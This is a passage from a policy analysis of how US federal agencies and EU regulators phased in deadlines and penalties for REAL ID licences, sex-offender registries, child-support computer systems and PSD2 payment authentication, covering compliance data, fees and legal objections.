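States that wanted more time after 2009 had to show "material compliance", which meant meeting a shorter checklist of requirements. Forty-six of the 56 jurisdictions (the states, five territories and the District of Columbia) told DHS they would miss that target, and in December 2009 the department suspended it to avoid disrupting holiday air travel. In March 2011 it moved the date for full compliance from May 2011 to January 2013, citing the recession's damage to state budgets. As the new date approached, DHS had found only 13 states compliant. It gave the others a "temporary deferment", during which federal agencies would keep accepting their licences.

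This is close to the bad outcome in the waiting model, where so many parties are unprepared that nobody expects the government to enforce. But the model treats compliance as all or nothing, and many states that officially refused to comply were already carrying out much of the standard. GAO's *Driver's License Security* (2012), a review by Congress's auditors, found that all 50 states, including the 17 that by then had laws against REAL ID, were checking Social Security numbers online. In 2003, only 25 states had checked them at all. Officials in most of the 11 states that GAO interviewed had seen fewer attempts to use counterfeit documents. Every state except Montana and Oklahoma had also taken federal grants for licence security.

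State laws against REAL ID often stopped a state from seeking certification but did not necessarily bar it from adopting individual measures. Licensing officials sometimes went further than their legislatures wanted. In Missouri, according to Harper, they were caught carrying out the Act's terms although state law prohibited it.

GAO investigators also tested the system by using counterfeit birth certificates and counterfeit out-of-state licences to apply for licences under invented names. They made five attempts in three states, and all five succeeded, most within about an hour. GAO had picked states with known weaknesses, so this isn't a national failure rate. But no state was checking birth certificates against the electronic records that existed for the purpose, and a system for finding out whether an applicant already held a licence in another state might not be fully running until 2023.

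DHS was partly responsible for the slow progress. For more than four years after its 2008 rule, it issued no written guidance on how to meet the identity verification requirements. Some state officials told GAO that they were wary of spending money on measures that might later be found not to comply. They therefore had reason to wait even if they did not expect another extension.

### Enforcement in four phases

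In December 2013 DHS replaced the single deadline with a schedule that began where refusing a licence would affect few people. For the first three months of each phase, guards told visitors with licences from non-compliant states about the rule but still let them in. After that, these visitors needed another form of identification. DHS's *Briefing Paper on the status of REAL ID* gives the planned dates for full enforcement, and its *REAL ID Federal Enforcement* gives the actual dates.

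| Phase | Where agencies stop accepting licences from non-compliant states | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restricted areas of DHS headquarters | 21 April 2014 | 21 April 2014 |
| 2 | Restricted areas of all federal facilities; nuclear power plants | 21 July 2014 | 21 July 2014 |
| 3 | Areas of federal facilities that are open to the public but require identification | 19 January 2015 | 19 January 2015 at lower-security sites; 10 October 2015 at higher-security and military sites |
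| 4 | Commercial flights | 2016 at the earliest | 22 January 2018 |

When the first notice period began in January 2014, 21 states were compliant and 20 states and territories had extensions, according to DHS. The other 15 were non-compliant. Extensions now ran for less than a year, and states had to show progress to renew them. About three-quarters of US drivers held licences from jurisdictions that were compliant or had an extension, so the threat of enforcement applied to a minority of drivers.

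That minority only partly overlapped with the states that had rebelled. Of the 17 states that GAO had listed in 2012 as having laws against REAL ID, DHS counted two (Georgia and Utah) as compliant at the end of 2013, while seven had extensions and eight were non-compliant. Five states not on GAO's list were also non-compliant, including New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts, which are neither small nor poor. Regan and Deering's findings therefore explain which states protested in the early years better than which were still non-compliant in 2014.

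The rules also set separate deadlines for individual card holders. From December 2014, agencies were due to refuse old-style licences from people born after 1 December 1964, even if their state had since become compliant. Since licences can last up to eight years, this would have penalised residents of states that had cooperated. DHS moved the card deadlines to October 2020 but left the phases against non-compliant states in place, so this extension, unlike the earlier ones, did not help the states that were holding out.

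In January 2016 DHS announced that enforcement for air travel would begin in two years. During 2017, legislatures in Alaska, Maine, Minnesota, Missouri, Montana, Oklahoma, Oregon, Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Washington passed laws that allowed their states to comply. All ten had been on GAO's list of 17. Many of these laws let residents choose between a compliant card and an ordinary one, so legislators could vote for compliance without forcing a federal identity card on anyone.

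By 22 January 2018 every state had either complied or obtained an extension, and TSA did not have to turn away any state's residents. Oklahoma and Oregon were the last two to comply. Oklahoma received its final extension when the previous one was about to expire, according to OK Energy Today's *Oklahoma Receives REAL ID Extension Until September 18, 2020* (2019). The State of Oklahoma's *Governor Stitt Praises DHS Certification of Oklahoma's REAL ID Compliance* (2020) describes three years of work on a new licensing system. On 10 September 2020, more than twelve years after the original deadline, DHS announced that all 50 states were compliant, according to AAAE's *DHS Announces That All 50 States Now Compliant with REAL ID Act* (2020), an alert from an association of airport executives.

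### Whether the phases worked

DHS believes they did. When TSA later proposed phasing in the rules for individual card holders, it argued that the approach to states had shown that phased enforcement can achieve compliance.

Jim Harper drew the opposite lesson from the department's record. In the Cato Institute's *Testimony Regarding SB 262*, he told New Hampshire legislators that they could safely keep refusing to comply. He argued that officers in federal uniforms would turn travellers away, so the public would blame DHS, TSA and Congress rather than the states. The department had given way even to Montana, South Carolina and Maine, states with small populations that it could have made an example of. He expected it to retreat again before the airport phase.

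The Supreme Court's concern about confused accountability bears on Harper's argument. Federal officers enforce REAL ID at the checkpoint, so travelers have little doubt about who is responsible. This puts the federal government at a disadvantage, because a state can refuse to comply and wait for its residents to get angry at the federal officers.

His account fits the years up to 2013 well, but his predictions for the following years were wrong. In 2014 he called REAL ID "dead, but it is walking dead", and he later thought TSA was unlikely to begin the trial period before the airport phase. DHS instead set an airport date and kept to it, and his target audience in New Hampshire complied along with everyone else. According to Security Today's *All States Now Compliant Ahead of REAL ID Deadline* (2020), most states became compliant in the four years before the announcement. Those years came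 after DHS set the airport date. Keeping IDentities Safe's *All 50 States Are REAL ID Compliant* (2020), a statement from a non-profit supporting the Act, credits an airport deadline with bringing in Oklahoma.

Harper's argument about what compliance meant is stronger. He pointed out that the 21 states DHS called compliant in 2013 had met only the shortened checklist. In *Phased-In REAL ID Enforcement Is out of Phase with the Law*, Harper (2024) still maintained that the department had certified states that did not satisfy the Act. The clearest example is probably the duty to open driver databases to other states. The Act includes this duty, but the Congressional Research Service could not find it in the corresponding section of the 2008 rule. If an agency can decide what counts as compliance, it can meet its own deadline by lowering the requirement.

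The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the department's threat grew more believable as fewer states remained exposed to it. In 2009, with 46 jurisdictions unprepared, enforcement would have disrupted air travel across most of the country. By 2014 the number was 15, and each renewable extension shielded another state from enforcement in exchange for evidence of progress. The early phases caused DHS little disruption, because visitors without valid licences did not create queues at its headquarters, and they showed that DHS would keep to a date. A government could push the waiting model back across its tipping point in roughly this way.

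There is no comparison group to test this explanation, because every state faced the same phases. State budgets also recovered after the recession, and agencies would have replaced old licensing computers at some point anyway. The airport date and the conditional extensions probably sped up certification, but there is no good way to tell by how much. Certification meant only that a state could issue compliant cards. In September 2020, 38 per cent of licence and identity card holders had one, so most of the work of enforcing the standard against individuals remained.

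### A penalty that states can afford

In the Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act of 2006 (SORNA), Congress put pressure on states through their funding rather than by inconveniencing their residents. The Act sets minimum rules for state registers of people convicted of sex offences. It sorts offenders into three tiers by offence and requires them to register for 15 years, 25 years or life, depending on the tier. Those in the highest tier must report in person every three months. A state that does not "substantially implement" these rules loses 10 per cent of its Byrne JAG grant, the main federal grant for state and local criminal justice.

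The original deadline was July 2009. The Act let the attorney general grant two one-year extensions, and the Justice Department used both, which moved the deadline to July 2011. The department then began to deduct the 10 per cent. Unlike DHS, it has been willing to impose the penalty, perhaps because slightly reducing a police grant does not leave passengers stranded.

The deduction has not persuaded many states to comply, and most have chosen to lose the money every year. GAO's *Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act* (2013) found that 19 states and territories had substantially implemented the standard. Another 17 had applied and fallen short, though 15 of them met at least half the requirements. In the early 2020s the Justice Department's list contained 18 states and four territories, a net gain of three in roughly a decade.

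Many of them save money this way. The Justice Policy Institute, an advocacy group critical of the Act, estimated in 2008 that compliance would cost California about $59 million in the first year, while the state stood to lose about $2.2 million in grant money. The first year of compliance would therefore cost as much as 27 years of penalties. The estimates are rough, because the institute scaled them up from figures for Virginia, but even a quarter of that cost would equal nearly seven years of penalties. The penalty also stays at 10 per cent however long a state fails to comply, and the state can apply to get the money back if it spends it on implementing SORNA.

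Some states also think that the standard is bad policy. It requires them to register some offenders as young as 14 and to apply the rules to people convicted before the Act. In 2009, Ohio became the first state to comply, but two years later its supreme court ruled that the state could not apply its new law to people who had offended before the law existed. Other states had been classifying offenders by assessing each person's risk and did not want to switch to tiers based on the conviction. Zgoba, Miner and colleagues (2016), in *The Adam Walsh Act*, followed released offenders in four states and found that standard risk-assessment tools were better than the federal tiers at identifying those who reoffended.

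The Justice Department has tried to meet these objections by accepting substantial rather than complete implementation and, in 2011, by allowing states to leave juveniles off their public websites. Few states have joined since then, probably because their remaining objections are to the core of the standard or because the penalty is too low for the details to matter. A larger penalty would probably bring in more states. But if the federal tiers really are worse at identifying dangerous offenders, those states would have paid to replace a better system.

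### A penalty that rises every year

State child-support agencies find absent parents and collect payments from them. The federal government pays about two-thirds of their running costs, which gives it far more leverage than it has through a police grant. The Family Support Act of 1988 required every state to have a single statewide computer system for this work by 1 October 1995, and the federal government offered to pay 90 per cent of the development cost.

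Only Montana had a certified system by that date, and Congress moved the deadline to 1 October 1997. GAO's *Strong Leadership Required to Maximize Benefits of Automated Systems* (1997) reported that 12 states had certified systems that spring and that states had spent about $2.6 billion on automation since 1980. As with REAL ID, the detailed requirements came late. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did not complete them until 1993, well over halfway through the seven years that the 1988 Act allowed. States also had trouble managing large software contracts.

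A state that missed the 1997 date could lose all its federal child-support funding, and possibly its federal welfare grant as well. Like the EPA's power to halt car production, this penalty would have hurt people who had done nothing wrong, because without the money the agencies could not have collected payments for children. In 1998 Congress created an alternative penalty for states that were making a good-faith effort and agreed to a plan for finishing their systems. These states would lose only part of their child-support funding, at a rate that rose each year from 4 per cent to 8, 16, 25 and finally 30 per cent. HHS would cancel 90 per cent of the penalty for the year in which a state finished.

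Suppose a state receives $100 million a year in federal funding for the programme. If it never finishes, it loses $83 million over the first five years and $30 million in each year after that. If it finishes in the third year, it loses $13.6 million (4 + 8 + 1.6). The early penalties are small enough for HHS to impose without crippling the agency, and the later ones are large enough to get a governor's attention. The discount also gives a state that is close to finishing a strong reason to do so before the year ends.

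California faced rising penalties but could not comply quickly. Its 58 counties ran their own child-support programmes, and in 1997 the state cancelled its first attempt at a common system after spending about $100 million. It then proposed to link several county systems, but HHS insisted on a single statewide one. In 1999 the legislature took the programme away from county prosecutors and created a new state department to run it. By the time HHS certified the finished system in 2008, California had paid roughly $1.2 billion in penalties.

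The penalties probably helped to force that reorganisation, which counties had resisted for years. But the new system took most of a decade to build, and for much of that time more pressure could not have sped up the work. The penalties also cut California's child support funding, although the state covered much of the shortfall from its own budget. South Carolina took even longer. It was the last state to complete a system, around 2020, after some two decades of penalties and a long dispute with its contractor.

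Every state eventually complied with the child-support requirement, which supports the view that a penalty works if it is certain and costs a state more than it saves by waiting. But the child-support and sex-offender cases differed in more than the penalty. States broadly agreed that they needed better child-support computers, and the federal government paid for most of the development, whereas many states objected to SORNA itself. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference in results came from the size of the penalty.

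| | REAL ID | SORNA | Child-support systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | Federal agencies refuse licences from non-compliant states | Loss of 10% of a criminal justice grant, every year | Loss of 4% of child-support funding, rising to 30% |
| Original deadline for states | May 2008 | July 2009 | October 1995 |
| Later deadlines | 2009, 2011 and 2013, then phases from 2014 to 2018 | July 2011 | October 1997 |
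| Tolerance | Extensions even for states that refused to comply; later, extensions tied to progress | Partial implementation accepted; lost money available for work on the standard | Reduced penalties for states with an agreed plan; 90% off in the year a state finishes |
| Result | All 50 states certified by September 2020 | 18 states in the early 2020s | All states by about 2020; California in 2008 |

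## Warnings, fees and alternatives for people without a compliant ID

DHS was due to start refusing non-compliant cards in October 2020, when most cardholders still had one. It postponed the date three times, finally to 7 May 2025. In January 2025 TSA, which now runs the programme, issued a rule that kept this date but let each federal agency decide how gradually to start enforcement.

### A fixed date with optional leniency

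The rule bars federal agencies from accepting non-compliant cards from 7 May 2025. An agency may phase in the ban until 5 May 2027 if it decides this is appropriate after weighing security, its own operations and the effect on the public. It must publish its plan online and coordinate it with DHS, which reviews plans but does not approve them. An agency without a plan must enforce the ban in full from 7 May 2025.

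TSA (2025) subtitled its press release "Rule does not extend REAL ID deadline". This is correct, since the ban has applied to agencies since May 2025. But according to the rule, an agency's plan could include no enforcement at all for two years, which would in effect give visitors with old cards a two-year grace period at that agency.

TSA expected only about 18 of 434 agencies to phase in the ban. Most agencies have few visitors who must show identification, and the Defense Department was already moving to refuse old cards. One commenter concluded that the rule was unnecessary. But TSA screens about 2.5 million passengers a day, so if only 1 per cent had unusable cards, it would have to deal with 25,000 of them daily.

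The rule suggests two lenient ways to begin enforcement. Under informed compliance, a traveller without a compliant ID gets through with a written notice, which tells them to contact their state's licensing agency and explains what to expect next time. TSA thought this might work better than advertising, partly because the people who show their cards most often would get a notice first. But without a record of who has had a notice, the agency cannot treat repeat attempts differently from a first, so a traveller who realises this has little reason to hurry to get a compliant ID.

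An agency could instead allow, say, two attempts and refuse the third. It would have to keep a register, get each person to attest that their details were correct, and be able to prove that it had delivered each notice. It would also have to define an attempt. A passenger who flies out on Friday and home on Sunday cannot get a new licence in between, so TSA suggested counting all uses within a set period as one. The agency would probably also need to complete privacy assessments and get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which vets federal forms. TSA expected very few agencies to take on this work.

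TSA rejected another extension because the earlier ones had led people to put off getting a compliant ID. DHS had announced those extensions several months before the deadline, which removed the pressure just as people might have started to act. Another extension would also have given agencies that were ready to enforce a reason to wait.

TSA chose a two-year limit because many people show identification to a federal agency only once or twice a year, often for a holiday flight. With a one-year limit, someone first warned in the eleventh month might not have time to replace the card. States might also need a budget cycle to add staff. TSA thought three to five years would leave people with no sense of urgency. Some commenters complained that TSA had offered too little evidence for choosing two years, and its reply mostly repeated these reasons. Another commenter proposed four years, the shortest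 licence term among the more populous states, so that more people could switch when they renewed. TSA refused, partly because licence terms vary and many states still issue non-compliant cards at renewal.

### How fast people were getting the cards

In January 2024, 162.1 million of the country's 287.3 million licences and identity cards complied, or about 56 per cent. The number of compliant cards had grown by 0.56 per cent a month over the previous year. Sixteen more months at that rate give

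56 × 1.0056^16 ≈ 61.2 per cent

by May 2025. TSA also allowed for growth in the total number of cards, but it started from the unrounded 56.42 per cent and arrived at the same figure. At the same rate, the share would not reach 90 per cent until 2031. It may never get that high, because DHS has assumed since 2008 that only about 75 per cent of holders will ever want a compliant card. Many of the others have passports or rarely fly. TSA thinks the real ceiling is more likely to be above 75 per cent than below it.

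Growth in the number of compliant cards slowed from about 2.7 million a month in late 2019, when the deadline was less than a year away, to about 0.9 million a month in 2023. This fits TSA's view that extensions had taught people to wait, but the pandemic also closed licensing offices for part of the time in between, and the people who most wanted a card probably got one early.

TSA also compared phased enforcement with full enforcement by every agency from the first day. It forecast the following shares of compliant cards.

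| | May 2025 | May 2026 | May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enforcement from the first day | 70.0% | 79.7% | 85.7% |
| Phased, earlier growth continues | 61.2–66.0% | 65.0–74.1% | 69.1–83.4% |
| Phased, growth changes after the deadline | 61.2–66.0% | 66.9–72.1% | 73.1–78.8% |

TSA thus forecast that phasing would slow adoption. It accepted this to avoid queues at airports and licensing offices, although elsewhere in the rule it denied that phasing would discourage people from getting a card.

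The forecast for full enforcement is probably too high. TSA based it on 2007, when the US tightened document rules for travellers arriving from nearby countries. The State Department had expected about 15 million passport applications and received 18.6 million, which TSA treated as a 23 per cent surge. TSA assumed that an approaching REAL ID deadline would raise the total number of compliant cards by 23 per cent in about a year. But the passport surge was in new applications, not in the number of passports people held. If TSA had applied the 23 per cent to new REAL IDs instead, its forecast share for May 2025 would have been about 62 per cent rather than 70. Unless drivers reacted much more strongly than passport applicants had, phasing probably reduced adoption by less than the table suggests.

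### From free warnings to a $45 fee

On 6 May 2025, the day before the deadline, the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, said that travellers without a REAL ID could still fly. They might have to join a different queue or go through an extra step, CultureMap Austin reported. From the next day, staff told passengers without accepted identification that they were not compliant and sent some for additional screening, according to a DHS statement quoted by the law firm Miller Mayer.

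AEI's *REAL ID Day After-Action Report* (2025), a think-tank article hostile to the Act, called the result a stalemate. It argued that DHS had abandoned another deadline, but later and less clearly than before, so many people still believed they needed a compliant card to fly. The late announcement may have helped adoption. In Washington State, where an ordinary licence does not comply, MyNorthwest (2025) reported that appointments for compliant licences had been unavailable for months before the deadline and that people without an appointment waited three to four hours. If DHS had announced an extension in January, many of them would probably not have waited. DHS may find it harder to create such a rush again, because travellers have now seen that missing the deadline led only to a warning.

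For almost nine months, TSA warned passengers without a compliant ID but did not charge them. On 1 February 2026, it began charging them $45 to verify their identity another way. TSA had told airports to expect a fee of $15 to $20, according to AAAE's *TSA To Introduce New Alternative Identity Verification Program*, and it announced an $18 fee on 20 November 2025 before raising it to $45 on 1 December. Officials told the Associated Press that the programme would cost more than they had expected (*Still don't have a REAL ID?*, 2025).

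The paid check, called ConfirmID, replaced a free manual one. Afar's *Still Don't Have a Real ID?* explains that a traveller pays online, gives a name, address and date of birth, and takes the receipt to the checkpoint. The check also matches the traveller's photograph against government databases. Passengers who have not paid in advance may be delayed by 30 minutes or more. One payment covers any number of flights within ten days, so a traveller away for a fortnight would have to pay twice. If TSA cannot confirm who the person is, it does not refund the fee and may refuse to let them through.

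In November TSA described ConfirmID as optional. By December it planned to send every passenger without accepted identification to the service, according to AAAE's *TSA to Charge $45 to Travelers without a REAL ID* (2025). On its payment form, TSA still calls ConfirmID optional but says that people who decline may be unable to pass the checkpoint. An adult who wants to fly and has no other accepted document therefore has little choice but to use it.

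The fee has two purposes that could conflict. TSA's *Fee Development Report* (2025) sets the rate using data on the programme's costs and likely users, so the fee is meant to recover costs. DHS says it is also meant to encourage people to get a REAL ID. If more people get one, fewer will pay the fee, and each may have to pay more to cover the programme's fixed costs. A fee set to recover costs may also be too low to change behaviour, since it deters people from waiting only if it exceeds what they gain by waiting.

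In New Jersey, the $45 ConfirmID fee looks high enough to persuade most people to get a REAL ID. Newsroom America's *REAL ID Wait Times in New Jersey Fall* (2026) lists the price of a four-year REAL ID as $35, or $11 for an upgrade before the normal renewal period, so one use of ConfirmID costs more than either. But somebody who flies once every few years might sensibly pay the fee to avoid collecting documents and visiting a licensing office, and could keep doing so indefinitely.

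### What the airport figures count

In late April 2025, 81 per cent of travellers were showing compliant identification, according to DHS. By 1 December the figure was 94 per cent. On 21 January 2026 TSA's acting head said that about 6 per cent were still not showing accepted identification (Shepardson, *TSA says 6% of US air travelers not in compliance*, Reuters, 2026). Ten days after the fee took effect, TSA announced that 95 to 99 per cent of travellers were showing REAL IDs "or other acceptable forms of identification" (TripInfo, *TSA Successfully Rolls Out TSA ConfirmID*, 2026).

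The last phrase of that announcement means that the percentage includes people who show other accepted documents, so it does not measure adoption of REAL ID. Hindustan Times' *TSA ConfirmID* lists more than a dozen of these documents, including foreign passports, military and tribal identity cards, and veterans' health cards. TSA accepts identification for up to two years after it expires. If 60 of every 100 passengers show a REAL ID, 36 show a passport or another accepted document and 4 have nothing suitable, TSA can report 96 per cent compliance, although only 60 per cent used the card the Act was meant to promote.

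Airport figures also largely miss people who seldom fly. When DHS set its 75 per cent ceiling in 2008, it noted that a fifth of the population had never been on a commercial plane and that nearly half flew rarely or never.

The figures for cards themselves are much lower and vary widely between states. The 2025 rule gives national figures only up to January 2024, because TSA expected its later data, which ran to October, to produce similar forecasts. Wisconsin DMV (2026) reported nearly 72 per cent in May 2026. In New York, just over half of eligible residents, or more than 8.6 million people, had a compliant card (Hartley, 2026). About 4 million of the state's compliant cards are enhanced licences, a separate type that federal agencies also accept.

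| Measure | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Travellers showing accepted identification** | | |
| National | Late April 2025 | 81% |
| National | 1 December 2025 | 94% |
| National | 21 January 2026 | About 94% |
| National | 11 February 2026 | 95–99% |
| **Licence or identity card holders with a compliant card** | | |
| National | January 2024 | 56% |
| Wisconsin | May 2026 | Nearly 72% |
| New York | May 2026 | Just over half |

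In Washington State, 26 per cent of licences were enhanced at the start of 2025. MyNorthwest reported later that year that the share had "grown by 6%", probably meaning six percentage points, after more than 500,000 people had obtained one. About two-thirds of the state's drivers apparently still lacked a compliant licence after the rush before the deadline. WGNS (2026) cited a compliance rate of 99.5 per cent in Nebraska. It also reported that about 1.8 million people in Tennessee had chosen an ordinary licence over a compliant one, so some people without a REAL ID have decided against getting one rather than put it off.

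### Whether the deadline, the warnings or the fee worked

Most of the recorded rise in the share of travellers with accepted identification came before TSA announced ConfirmID in December 2025. The share rose by 13 points between April and December, before anyone had paid a fee. It then rose by another one to five points by February, which TSA presented as an improvement since the announcement. The first rise may partly reflect a change in definition, because it is unclear whether the April figure of 81 per cent included passports, as the later figures did.

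The underlying growth in compliant cards was probably too slow to explain the first rise. On the earlier trend, their share would have increased by only about two points between May and November 2025. Something else probably contributed, but the deadline took effect on the day the warnings began, so the airport figures cannot show which mattered more. The queues in Washington State suggest that the deadline prompted some people to act before any warnings began. Others may have reacted to publicity about the deadline.

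The evidence that the fee had an effect is weaker. The share of travellers without accepted identification was still about 6 per cent in late January, seven weeks after TSA announced the $45 charge. Any effect apparently came around the time TSA began charging. But TSA's early data cover about ten days in February, when there may have been fewer occasional travellers than during the winter holidays. Biometric Update's *TSA says new ConfirmID system boosts REAL ID use at airports* reports that the agency expected infrequent flyers to have more trouble at spring break. The range of 95 to 99 per cent is also imprecise, because it means that between 1 and 5 per cent of travellers could have lacked accepted identification.

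A fee can raise the compliance rate at airports without persuading anyone to get a REAL ID. TSA estimates that about 41 per cent of the population had a passport in 2023, and some people may have started bringing theirs to the airport. Others may have decided not to fly, which removes them from the calculation.

TSA could have run a better test by introducing the warnings or the fee a few months earlier at some randomly chosen airports and comparing them with the rest. But for fairness and simplicity, the 2025 rule required agencies to treat residents of every state alike. It would be easier to publish more of the monthly card counts that states have sent DHS since October 2019. These would at least show whether people got more cards before the deadline, after the warnings began or when the fee took effect.

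### Appointments at the licensing office

A warning only helps people who have time to act on it. At the start of 2026, New Jersey residents waited an average of 73 days for a REAL ID appointment, according to the governor's office. A resident facing that wait who was warned at the airport a month before their next flight could not have complied in time, so a fee would have charged them for the state's backlog.

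By November the wait had fallen to three days, and the state had issued 750,000 REAL IDs that year. Newsroom America reports that the state credited procedural changes rather than extra spending. The state began to accept electronic bank statements, utility statements and pay stubs as proof of residence, which halved failed transactions and repeat visits. It also simplified document checks and offered REAL ID services at seven more offices.

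These are the state's own claims, and demand may also have fallen once the most urgent applicants had their cards. But fewer failed visits would free appointments regardless of demand, and the state could have accepted electronic documents years earlier. The example supports TSA's argument that licensing agencies could use a phased period to fix bottlenecks, but it also suggests that some would not do so until after the deadline.

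When the State Department lacked the capacity for a rush of passport applications in 2007, processing times rose from about 5 weeks to between 10 and 12, and the department spent $42.8 million on extra staff, overtime and equipment. State agencies would have to handle a REAL ID rush, so the federal government could set the deadline without paying for most of the extra work.

### Legal, fairness and privacy objections

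Some legal objections are procedural. The 2025 rule took effect on the day of publication, although the law normally requires a major rule to wait 60 days. GAO's *Minimum Standards for Driver's Licenses and Identification Cards* (2025) found that no exception applied. Skipping the wait probably made little practical difference, because Congress received the rule on 22 January and 60 days from then would have ended well before the May deadline.

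A more serious complaint is that each agency's plan works like a regulation but skips the process for making one. Papers, Please!'s *TSA issues new non-rules for REAL-ID*, from a group that campaigns against ID requirements for travel, argued that agencies could change who gets in by editing a web page, with no public comment. TSA replied that the plans cannot change the standard for a compliant card and that the Act already makes each agency responsible for deciding what to accept, though this may make little difference to a traveller turned away under one of the plans.

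The AEI article goes further and argues that the Act gives TSA no authority to turn away residents of compliant states. The Act bars agencies from accepting a licence "unless the State is meeting the requirements", and DHS has certified every state, so on this reading a resident of any certified state could fly with an old card. But the Act also lets states issue ordinary cards marked as unacceptable to federal agencies, which would make little sense if agencies had to accept them. So the argument seems stronger for the 14 million older cards that had no marking in January 2024 than for the 110 million marked ones.

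ConfirmID has drawn separate legal objections. Papers, Please! (2026) pointed out that TSA had issued no regulation for it, published no privacy notice and obtained no OMB approval to collect the information. Frommer's argued that without OMB approval the government cannot legally penalise anyone for refusing to provide the information. A court would have to decide whether keeping someone off a flight counts as a penalty.

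TSA says the fee is fair because travellers without accepted identification, rather than taxpayers, should pay for the extra check. This is reasonable for people who could easily have obtained a card, but harder to defend for those who live far from a licensing office, cannot take time off work or struggle to obtain the documents. Commenters on the 2025 rule also raised concerns about people who have changed their names through marriage or divorce. *REAL ID enforcement is here* (Jaffin, 2026), a guide for women, also covers name changes and notes that repeated postponements had made the deadline easy to ignore. TSA's main answer to people who had trouble meeting the requirements was to refer them to their state licensing agency.

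Charging for access also changed what the government records. A passenger who got a free warning under the simplest plan left no record of it. ConfirmID requires personal details and a payment. Miller Mayer's *TSA Launches Alternative ID Verification Program and Fee* (2025) quotes the November notice as saying TSA would match users to their results on a government watch list. The fee therefore requires some of the data collection that most agencies were expected to avoid by choosing the notice-only model.

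### What could change in May 2027

The fee was still $45 in mid-November 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Flying for the Holidays Without a REAL ID Costs $45* (2026). There was no sign at that time that DHS had moved the full enforcement date from 5 May 2027. From that date, no agency may accept a non-compliant card for an official purpose.

The paid check can probably continue. The 2025 rule governs which state cards agencies accept, and TSA wrote in it that its other identity checks would not change. ConfirmID treats a passenger with an old licence as having no accepted identification and tries to identify them from databases. One possible weakness in this argument is that users must also bring any government-issued identification they have, which may well be the old licence. TSA could answer that the licence only supports the check and does not replace it.

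TSA also has a strong practical reason to keep the paid check. Even if 99 per cent of travellers brought accepted identification, about 25,000 a day would not, the number TSA used in 2025 to illustrate the risk of disruption. At 95 per cent, the number would be 125,000. Biometric Update's *TSA’s new identity verification fee signals major shift in post–REAL ID enforcement* calls the fee a "safety valve", and removing it would bring back the threat that DHS has been avoiding since 2008.

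If ConfirmID stays, full enforcement may change little at airports, where travellers without accepted identification already have to pay. It should matter more at any federal building that still admits people with a warning, because ConfirmID covers only airport checkpoints. A reliable database check could serve almost as well as a card if the purpose of the standard is to know who is boarding a plane. But if the purpose is to have nearly everyone carry a compliant card, a permanent paid alternative will leave some people with no reason to get one.

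## Announced grace periods whose results were measured

TSA's figures cannot separate the effect of its deadline from that of its warnings. Two other rollouts were better documented. In 2019, European regulators agreed to delay enforcing new identity checks on online card payments. In the winter of 2017–18, US truck inspectors were lenient for three and a half months with drivers who lacked electronic logbooks. In both cases, the authorities announced their leniency before the requirement took effect. Both rollouts also produced data on the harm lawmakers wanted to reduce, which is the hardest of the four measures of success to obtain.

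### Two proofs of identity for an online payment

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires "strong customer authentication" (SCA) for most electronic payments. A bank must confirm the customer's identity with at least two of three kinds of proof: something only the customer knows (such as a password), something only the customer has (such as a phone), and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). The proofs must be independent, so that stealing one does not give a thief the other. For an online payment, the check must also generate a code tied to the amount and the recipient, so that an intercepted code cannot be used for any other purchase. Banks may skip the check on some low-risk payments, including many under €30.

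The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank regulators, drafted the detailed rules, which became law in March 2018 and applied from 14 September 2019. The EBA (2019) explained that the rules name no authentication method so that they stay neutral between technologies. Firms can therefore adopt a better method without waiting for the law to change, but many were unsure which methods would comply. The EBA settled several of these questions in an opinion on 21 June 2019, twelve weeks before the rules applied. For instance, the number and security code printed on a card do not count as proof of something the customer knows or has, although many online shops asked for nothing else.

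A bank could not fix this alone, because an authenticated payment also needs software at the shop and at the firm that processes the shop's card payments, much as catalytic converters needed unleaded petrol. If banks had refused every unauthenticated payment on 14 September, they would have turned away honest customers of shops that weren't ready. A study commissioned by the payments company Stripe estimated the possible loss of business in the first year at €57 billion, though Stripe sold software for handling the new checks.

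The June opinion therefore let national regulators give payment firms limited extra time before enforcement. To qualify, a firm had to draw up a migration plan, agree it with its regulator and carry it out quickly. The legal date stayed the same, because the EBA had no power to change it.

National regulators soon diverged. Fieldfisher's *New deadline for strong customer authentication*, a law firm's briefing, described a rapid series of announcements in which some regulators offered no flexibility. Because each sale depends on the policy of the customer's bank, a shop selling across Europe could lose sales in one country over non-compliance that the regulator in a neighbouring country tolerated.

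On 16 October, a month after the duty began to apply, the EBA set 31 December 2020 as the common end date of the grace period for online card payments. It also set milestones for payment firms and asked national regulators to report on progress. Simmons & Simmons' *Strong Customer Authentication* (2019) called this a harmonised period of "regulatory forbearance". Fieldfisher called it a new deadline replacing the September one, which is probably how many shops understood it. Even the EBA (2025), in a press release on payment fraud, dated the requirement to 2020.

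The September date still affected who paid for fraud. Under PSD2, customers whose bank does not require SCA bear no loss from a fraudulent payment unless they took part in the fraud. If the shop or its payment firm cannot accept SCA, it must reimburse the customer's bank. ECIJA, a Spanish law firm, told clients that payment firms therefore had good reason to migrate quickly.

In the waiting model, this liability resembles the fee that a firm pays whether or not the deadline holds. But card networks already made shops pay for much of the fraud on unauthenticated payments, so many of the shops that had not adopted the checks had presumably decided that fraud was cheaper. A hypothetical shop with online sales of €1 million a month, a profit margin of 20 per cent and fraud of 0.2 per cent loses €2,000 a month to fraud. If the checks drive away 3 per cent of sales, the shop loses €6,000 a month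 in profit, so it will wait to adopt them until banks start to refuse its payments.

### Refusing the largest payments first

Several countries phased in enforcement rather than starting it in full at the end of 2020. Germany started on 15 January 2021 with payments above €250, lowered the threshold to €150 on 15 February and covered all payments from 15 March. France started in October 2020 with payments above €2,000 and gradually lowered the threshold, covering all payments by mid-May 2021.

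When a payment above the threshold arrived without authentication or a valid exemption, the bank could return a "soft decline", a refusal that lets the shop resubmit the payment with authentication. A shop with working software could then ask the customer to confirm the purchase and often save the sale, but other shops lost it.

Suppose a shop takes 900 payments of €40 and 100 payments of €400 each month. At a threshold of €250, banks check only a tenth of the payments, but these account for 53 per cent of the money. If one check in ten fails because of faulty software, the shop loses 10 sales in the first month rather than 100, and it can repair the fault before the threshold falls. However, thieves can also read the schedule and keep their purchases below the threshold.

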